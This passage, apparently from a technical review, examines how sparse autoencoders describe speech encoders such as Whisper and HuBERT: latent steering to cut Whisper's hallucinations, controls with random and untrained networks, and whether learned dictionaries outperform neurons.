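In a June 2026 study of Whisper's hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues applied the same SAEs to Whisper small and large-v3 and tested the results on 26,963 non-speech clips that they hadn't used to choose latents or settings. They also steered Whisper without an SAE. They subtracted the average activation vector for clips on which Whisper hallucinated from the average for other non-speech clips, then added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream.

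Their definition of a hallucination was broader than the one in *AudioSAE*. A clip counted if Whisper's no-speech probability was below 0.6 or its confidence in the text it produced was high. This is one reason the starting rates are so much higher. The table gives results for steering in the last encoder layer unless it names other layers.

| Model and method | Hallucinations | Word error, clean English | Character error, Chinese |
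|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small, without an SAE | 65.55% | 3.53% | 32.25% |
| Small, without an SAE, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.60% | 4.98% | 62.38% |
| Small, 25 latents | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, without an SAE | 82.37% | 4.11% | 5.62% |
| Large-v3, 10 latents | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |

Steering with latents was far more effective than steering with the difference between averages. In large-v3, changing 10 of the 10,240 latents removed about two thirds of the hallucinations and hardly affected clean English speech. Steering in two layers lowered the hallucination rate slightly more, to 27.33%, but raised word error to 3.70%. Another method, which fine-tunes a few attention heads in the decoder, did better on the one non-speech dataset where Aparin and colleagues compared them. It reduced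 hallucinations to 15.51% with a word error of 2.19%, compared with 19.88% and 3.70% for steering in two layers.

The results for Chinese were much worse, with character error in Whisper small rising from 21.96% to 79.01%. Aparin and colleagues point out that the SAE's training data included no Chinese speech, and that inserting the SAE without steering already made Chinese transcripts worse. An SAE can miss features that are rare or absent in its training data, even if the encoder uses them. But steering without an SAE also raised the error in Whisper small, so the SAE isn't the only cause.

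#### Why latent steering works better

Both methods change the activations in nearly the same way. In the SAE equations, the rebuilt vector is x̂ = zD + c. If s lists the amount to add to each latent and α is the strength, steering gives

(z + αs)D + c = x̂ + αsD

The last term is the same for every frame and recording. Adding a fixed amount to 10 latents therefore adds one fixed vector to the reconstruction, just as steering without an SAE adds one fixed vector to the original activations.

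So the better results show that the dictionary and classifier together found a more effective vector than subtracting averages did, not that Whisper uses latents as its units. This isn't surprising, because a difference between averages includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of clips, whether or not it contributes to hallucinations. A fairer comparison would add the SAE's vector, αsD, to Whisper's original activations. That would separate the benefit of a better direction from the effect of replacing the activations with a reconstruction.

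Aparin and colleagues also tried multiplying the chosen latents instead of adding to them. In Whisper small, adding reduced hallucinations more than multiplying did when they changed only a few latents. Multiplying can't change a latent whose activation is zero, so they suggest that some hallucinations depend on latents that should be active but aren't. Adding can switch those latents on, but it also switches them on in frames where they don't belong. The fact that adding reduces hallucinations is therefore weak evidence about what any single latent does in normal use.

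Steering 25 latents worked in Whisper small's last layer, but when Aparin and colleagues used the same settings in the first layer, the word error rate rose to 123.95%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) They had tuned the settings only for the last layer, so this result doesn't rule out steering in early layers.

### How concentrated is the evidence in other audio models?

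*AudioSAE* and the hallucination study both found that a small part of the dictionary can contain most of the information needed to tell two classes apart. In the hallucination study, a classifier stopped improving at around 50 to 100 latents. Such concentration is one aim of using SAEs on audio. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) argues for high sparsity because only a few dimensions should then represent each factor.

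Encoders seem to differ in how many latents carry the evidence for a label. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven audio encoders without retraining any of them. In CLAP-HTSAT, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight latents on average. Speech encoders spread it over larger sets of more polysemantic latents.

CLAP-HTSAT was trained to match recordings to written descriptions, which favoured separating the kinds of sounds that people name. Whisper and HuBERT were not trained this way. An encoder may use many latents for a label simply because its training didn't require it to represent anything that corresponds to that label. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well the labels fit each encoder than of whether speech encoders distribute all their features.

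Batra and colleagues also added noise and other distortions to the audio. Whisper small's activation vectors kept pointing in similar directions, but the latents that the classifier relied on stopped being active, and Whisper small's score fell more than any other encoder's. A small change in a vector can push a latent below its cut-off. Researchers who find a latent for laughter in clean recordings should therefore check that it still works in noisy ones.

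In the same audit, transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variation in an encoder's next layer. Yet in Whisper small, none of the routes that the transcoders found between layers was specific to a single class. Across all the encoders, how well a transcoder predicted the next layer correlated only weakly (0.123) with how monosemantic it was.

#### A dictionary with 64 latents

Single latents had much stronger links to acoustic properties in a study of Parkinson's disease. Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (*From Black Box to Biomarker*, 2025) built a detector on top of Whisper small, which they left unchanged. The detector combined each recording's frames into one vector, from which it predicted whether the speaker had the disease. They trained an SAE with just 64 latents on these vectors.

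One latent had a correlation of 0.85 with spectral flux, which measures how quickly the sound changes from frame to frame. Another had a correlation of 0.82 with spectral flatness, which measures how noise-like a sound is. A third had a correlation of 0.74 with whether the recording was in English or French. Replacing the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the detector's F1 score by less than two percentage points, so the reconstruction kept most of what the detector used.

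This concentration may come from the detector more than from Whisper. The detector's layers had learned to separate patients from healthy speakers and could discard other information. The latents for flux and flatness also had correlations of −0.94 and 0.98 with the detector's final prediction. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.84 in magnitude between the two latents, so they may be two versions of one "sounds like Parkinson's" score.

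Plantinga and colleagues found no latent that correlated strongly with the speaker's sex or age, but they note that such properties could still be spread across several latents. They didn't remove any latents to test this. Their dictionary also uses only one vector per recording, so it can't show how Whisper represents individual phones.

#### Accent in audio codecs

SAEs have also had some success with audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound and rebuild it. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines SAEs with linear probes to connect the internal vectors of audio generators to acoustic properties.

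Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a codec's accent information lies in which latents are active or in how strongly they are active. They averaged each codec's vectors over a recording, trained SAEs on the averages and used the latents to distinguish American from British speakers. They gave one classifier only a list of the active latents, and another only the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, with no indication of which latents they belonged to.

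Two of the codecs, SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, were trained partly to imitate HuBERT and WavLM. For these, knowing which latents were active was much more useful than knowing how strong they were. With the sparsest dictionaries, the list of active latents gave F1 scores about 7 to 10 points lower than the codec's original vectors did, while the strengths alone gave scores 19 to 39 points lower. For DAC, which was trained without such a model to imitate, the strengths alone scored only 3 to 5 points lower than the original vectors and did better than the list of active latents.

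The DAC result is odd because a sorted list of strengths can't identify any particular sound. It may instead reflect properties of the whole recording, such as loudness or quality. The recordings came from 11 datasets, so the British and American speakers may have been recorded differently, in which case the classifier could have been detecting the dataset rather than their accents. Testing on British and American speakers recorded in the same way would rule this out.

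Accent also became harder to detect as the dictionaries became sparser. When Wang and colleagues limited the number of active latents to 5% of the codec's dimensions, every codec scored lower on the American–British test than it did with its original vectors. The drop mostly shrank towards zero as they allowed more active latents. They interpret a large drop as a sign that a codec spreads accent over many dimensions. It could also mean that the SAE used its few active latents for stronger or more common properties, since it was trained only to rebuild the vector.

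## Do learned dictionaries describe speech encoders better than neurons do?

The results from Whisper and HuBERT can't show whether learned dictionaries describe speech encoders better than neurons do, mainly because most neuron studies measured the feed-forward hidden layer, while most sparse autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream. A fair comparison also needs controls, because random directions, untrained networks and partly random dictionaries can all produce units that are easy to name.

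### Interpretable latents don't rule out interpretable neurons

The coordinates of the residual stream are close to arbitrary, so latents trained there should be easier to interpret than the coordinates, however interpretable the neurons are.

Suppose each of the 3,072 neurons in a HuBERT BASE block responded to exactly one feature. Each active neuron would add a value vector to the stream. Because the stream has only 768 coordinates, these vectors would have to overlap. An ideal SAE would learn one latent for each vector, with weights on hundreds of coordinates. A researcher who looked only at the SAE would correctly report distributed features in superposition, even though every neuron was monosemantic.

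*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, distinguishes two kinds of superposition. Representational superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the model stores already computed features in fewer dimensions than there are features. Computational superposition occurs in the hidden layer, where the neurons have to compute more features than there are neurons. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other, and Gurnee and colleagues expect more interference in the computational kind because the activation function acts on the mixture of features.

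Researchers know what an SAE should find in one small language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained the model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. Another language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

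They then trained an SAE on the feed-forward output of one layer, with the correct numbers of total and active latents. For each neuron, they found the decoder vector most similar to the neuron's value vector. The cosine similarities averaged 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the same output from the layer's input, reached 0.709. So an SAE on a layer's output can miss much of what clean neurons contribute.

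This doesn't show that speech encoders such as Whisper and HuBERT, which have dense layers, contain neurons that each hold a single feature. When the same team trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

### Random directions

For some directions in a layer, the top-activating examples will share a theme even if the model doesn't use the direction to represent anything. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined in a small language model, Pythia 70M, responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases. Yet in a search of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have given the neuron a precise label that left out the many other phrases it responds to.

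Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in effect tested many random directions. They trained an SAE on a language model's residual stream but kept the encoder vectors at their random starting values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. A language model described 200 latents from their top examples, then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of the passages activated it, so guessing would score 50%. Latents from a fully trained SAE averaged 90%. About 30% of the latents with random encoder vectors scored above 70%.

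Reid labelled 40 of 50 neurons in Whisper tiny, but we also need to know how many of 50 random directions in the same layer she would have labelled. If the number is 10, the neurons are easier to label than random directions, but if it is 35, most of her labels reflect the recordings and the listener's skill at finding patterns. Someone could check this in an afternoon or two by mixing 50 neurons with 50 random directions and labelling all 100 without knowing which is which.

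### Rotated neurons

Researchers can test a listener's labels by mixing the neurons with random directions and not telling the listener which are which. They can also rotate the whole layer to test whether the neurons' axes detect a known property better than other axes do. This second test needs no listener.

Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this with the hidden layers of language models. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. For each compound, they collected 2,000 passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with a word pair containing only one of its two words. They picked the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets, trained a separate classifier on each neuron, and recorded how well the best 50 did on new passages. Then they repeated the procedure on random mixtures of the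 neurons, which they made by multiplying the activations by each of five random matrices. Individual neurons predicted the compounds better than the random mixtures did.

The matrix's entries were independent random numbers, so its directions were not exactly perpendicular and it was not strictly a rotation. This hardly matters for classifiers that use one direction at a time, since each direction is random either way. It could matter more for classifiers that combine several directions, where the original neurons also generally did better.

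The neurons that beat the random mixtures were still polysemantic. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Their sum, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. The neuron axes can therefore be meaningful even if no single neuron holds the feature. A feature spread over three neurons is distributed, but it is much closer to a single-neuron feature than to one spread over 3,072.

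De Varda and colleagues ran their rotation test only on the residual stream. Repeating Gurnee and colleagues' test on the hidden layer of a speech encoder would require training only simple classifiers.

The result could differ between kinds of feature. Gurnee and colleagues argue that short phrases suit superposition because only one can occur at a given position, so two phrases are never present together to interfere with each other. Properties of a whole text, such as being in French, suit it less well, and the team found neurons that each seemed dedicated to one such property. Setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

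Speech has both kinds of feature. If the argument carries over to speech encoders, phones would be more likely to share neurons, and properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker's gender, would be more likely to have dedicated neurons. A comparison based only on phones could then understate how well neurons describe the encoder.

### Untrained networks

A latent can also be easy to name because the input is well organised, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of copies with random weights. For some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. For others, they kept the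 trained word vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and judged which words in a passage activated them. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest models. As a further control, the team fed a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

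A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, which is enough for an SAE to learn a latent for that word. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if they tracked more abstract features, while in random networks they kept responding to only one or a few words.

This control matters at least as much for speech, because speech sounds already differ in the waveform. The hiss of [s] and the hum of [m] should produce different vectors in an untrained HuBERT, and an SAE might well learn a latent for each. Mohamed and colleagues found that an untrained HuBERT separated speaker and phone directions fairly well in its last layers. Choi and colleagues recovered many phonetic analogies from a simple summary of the spectrum.

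Untrained networks do much worse on some tests. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a transformer trained on chess games, in which researchers scored SAE latents by how well they detected known facts about the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs on an untrained transformer. A test based on phone labels would also check latents against known answers, so it should be stricter than one based on written descriptions. But it would probably be less strict than the chess test, because a phone is easier to detect in a spectrogram than a chess position is in a list of moves.

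### Dictionaries with random parts

The last control randomises part of the SAE and keeps the trained network unchanged. Besides the SAE with a frozen encoder, Korznikov and colleagues trained one with a frozen decoder, whose directions stayed random while the encoder learned. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The table shows scores for two kinds of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for its latents).

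| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given here | 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | not given here | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

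The soft-frozen SAE nearly matched the trained one, but its directions were far from random by the end of training. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a direction to turn about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in that layer would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions, which are stricter controls, were clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts.

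The row on detecting concepts is the most worrying for speech research. The frozen decoder did as well as the trained one, and with tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some latent will track almost any broad concept. Aparin and colleagues also searched thousands of latents for the best detectors of laughter and whispering. They would need to run the same search on a frozen SAE to find out how much of the detectors' success came from the learned directions.

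A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 feature directions to within a cosine of 0.8, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. *AudioSAE* used BatchTopK, so it may have the same problem, though speech activations may contain fewer independent features per dimension than the 32 in this test.

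Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict against SAEs. Shi and colleagues add that the fact-changing test was informative only at layer 12, because trained and control SAEs both scored near 0.5 at the other two sites. They also cite another causal test, of how a language model handles names, in which a frozen decoder did much worse than trained SAEs.

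Some speech studies included related controls, such as Chowdhury and colleagues' random coordinates and Mohamed and colleagues' untrained network, but neither involved an SAE. Aparin and colleagues repeated training from a new seed, which tests whether latents are stable but not whether a random dictionary would score as well.

### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

In language models, the apparent advantage of SAEs over neurons shrank once researchers measured neurons in the right place. The evidence comes from studies of circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Marks and colleagues of how Pythia 70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

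Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the score m is its preference for "are" over "is". Removing a unit means replacing its activation with its average over the dataset. For a circuit C,

faithfulness = (m with only C left − m with everything removed) / (m of the full model − m with everything removed)

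Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but measured with the circuit C removed and the rest of the model left in place. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8, the rest of the model scores 0.2, and the model with everything removed scores 0. Then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

Earlier comparisons treated the outputs of the feed-forward block as its neurons, but the second linear map has already mixed the neurons together by that point. Arora and colleagues used the hidden layer instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller and much closer in size to the SAE circuits.

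The other change was to replace Integrated Gradients, the usual method for choosing units, with RelP. Both methods estimate how strongly a unit affects m by multiplying the change in its activation between two sentences ("The parents" and "The parent") by a gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations (10 in this study), while RelP needs only one gradient. RelP treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, so that the model behaves like a linear one near the input sentence. The team used this simplified model only to rank the units and tested the circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with the SAEs.

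Speech researchers could make the same two changes. In Whisper, m could be how much higher the decoder scores "bat" than "pat", and RelP could rank the encoder's neurons by their effect on m. Recordings never line up frame by frame as neatly as sentences do word by word, but Arora and colleagues report that their findings also held without paired sentences.

The study doesn't show that neurons would do as well in Whisper. Llama uses gated units and processes text, and choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow task. A small circuit can also contain polysemantic neurons, since the test only measures what the neurons do for that task. The SAEs reconstructed the feed-forward output, the attention output and the residual stream, but not the feed-forward hidden layer, where the neurons are. So even this study didn't compare neurons and latents in exactly the same place.

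### Dense activations and latents in speaking assessment

In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) compared activations with SAE latents at the same points in a speech system. They studied two models that grade the spoken English of language learners, to find out whether the grades depended on factors such as the speaker's first language. One grader combines Whisper's output for the audio with a transcript. The other applies BERT, a text model, to the transcript alone.

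For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the original activations and took its weights as the property's direction. They then trained a TopK SAE on the same activations, trained a second classifier on its latents, and used the SAE's decoder to map that classifier's weights to a direction in the original space.

For each direction, they tested how accurately the classifier detected the property and whether moving along the direction would change the grade. In the table, 1 means no effect on the grade, and a value below 1 means that more of the property raises the grade. A2 is a basic level of proficiency.

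| Grader and layer | Property | Direction from activations | Direction from latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 20 units | At least A2 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| BERT, 20 units | First language Dutch | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Whisper, 2,048 units | At least A2 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Whisper, 2,048 units | First language Dutch | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Whisper, 64 units | First language Dutch | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The latents made the properties easier to detect, but most of the resulting directions had less effect on the grade. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the SAE didn't improve their measurement of bias. It seems more likely that the SAE lost something the graders use than that the latent directions were purer. The original "Dutch" direction may have included some proficiency, since Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on average, and removing that proficiency would weaken the direction's effect.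 But the effect of the A2 direction usually weakened as well, and proficiency is what the graders are supposed to measure.

The improvement in detection is harder to judge, because the accuracies that Labroo and colleagues list for the original activations come from the training set of 1,657 speakers. With 2,048 inputs, a linear classifier can usually split these speakers perfectly into any two groups, even random ones, unless a penalty on its weights prevents it. The SAE for that layer has 6,144 latents, which makes separation even easier. Accuracy on new speakers would show whether the latents describe the properties better.

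This study examined only layers in the graders, which come after the speech encoder. Its classifiers also used every unit at once, so the study compares directions with directions and doesn't show how well single neurons would do. The vowel test in *AudioSAE* did compare a few latents with a few original coordinates inside HuBERT, but those were coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons.

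### A test that could decide between them

A decisive test would use one feed-forward hidden layer, such as the 3,072 neurons in a middle block of Whisper small, where the decoder's output would show the effect of an intervention. Researchers would describe the same activation vectors in three ways:

1. the original neurons, after GELU;
2. the same neurons after a random rotation;
3. the latents of an SAE trained on this layer.

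An SAE with eight times as many latents as neurons has 24,576 chances to contain a good detector of [m], while the neurons have 3,072. A fair test would compare the SAE with eight random rotations, which also supply 24,576 directions, and compare the neurons with a second SAE that has only 3,072 latents. An SAE with frozen random directions would show how high a score is possible without learning in the dictionary, and one trained on a copy of Whisper with random weights would show how high a score is possible without learning in the encoder.

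The number of active units should also match. If the SAE keeps an average of 50 latents per frame, the researchers should also keep an average of 50 neurons and 50 rotated units per frame, after putting all units on a common scale so that they don't keep only the units whose values are generally large.

The recordings need many speakers and a phone label on every frame. Researchers would choose the best units for each phone using some speakers and test them on others. They should also calculate the score within each speaker before averaging across speakers. If women say most of the [m]s in the recordings, a unit that responds to women's voices would seem to detect [m] when all the frames are pooled, even though it would do no better than chance within a single speaker.

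A suitable score for a unit is the probability that it is more active in a random [m] frame than in a random frame of another phone from the same speaker. Researchers could then give a classifier two, five, 20 or more units and record how many neurons and how many dictionary features it needs. They should repeat this for broader classes such as nasals, for phones in particular contexts, and for gender, which would require comparing different speakers.

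A property that takes several neurons to detect isn't necessarily distributed. For example, three neurons that hold separate features for [m], [n] and [ng] would together detect nasals. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active together. If only one of the three is active in each nasal frame, "nasal" is a union of separate features. If all three are active in most nasal frames, the property may be spread across them, though they could also hold three features that usually occur together.

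For the interventions, researchers would take new recordings of words like "bat" and change a fixed number of units during the [b] to make the decoder rank "pat" above "bat". All three descriptions refer to the same hidden vector, so they could scale the changes until each moves the block's output by the same distance. For the SAE, adding its decoder vectors to the original activations would be better than replacing the activations with a reconstruction, which would introduce errors. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. The best description is the one that shifts the speech decoder furthest towards "pat" while altering the fewest other words.

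| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neurons match the latents, and both beat the rotations | Features mostly line up with single neurons |
| Latents beat the neurons, and the neurons beat the rotations | Features are spread over small groups of neurons, or only some features line up |
| Latents beat the neurons, and the neurons match the rotations | Features are directions with no special relation to the neurons |
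| Latents match the frozen SAE or the SAE on the random network | The score doesn't measure what the dictionary or the encoder has learned |

If the detection scores and the interventions disagree, as they did for the speaking graders, the interventions should count for more, because a classifier can detect information that Whisper's later layers never use.
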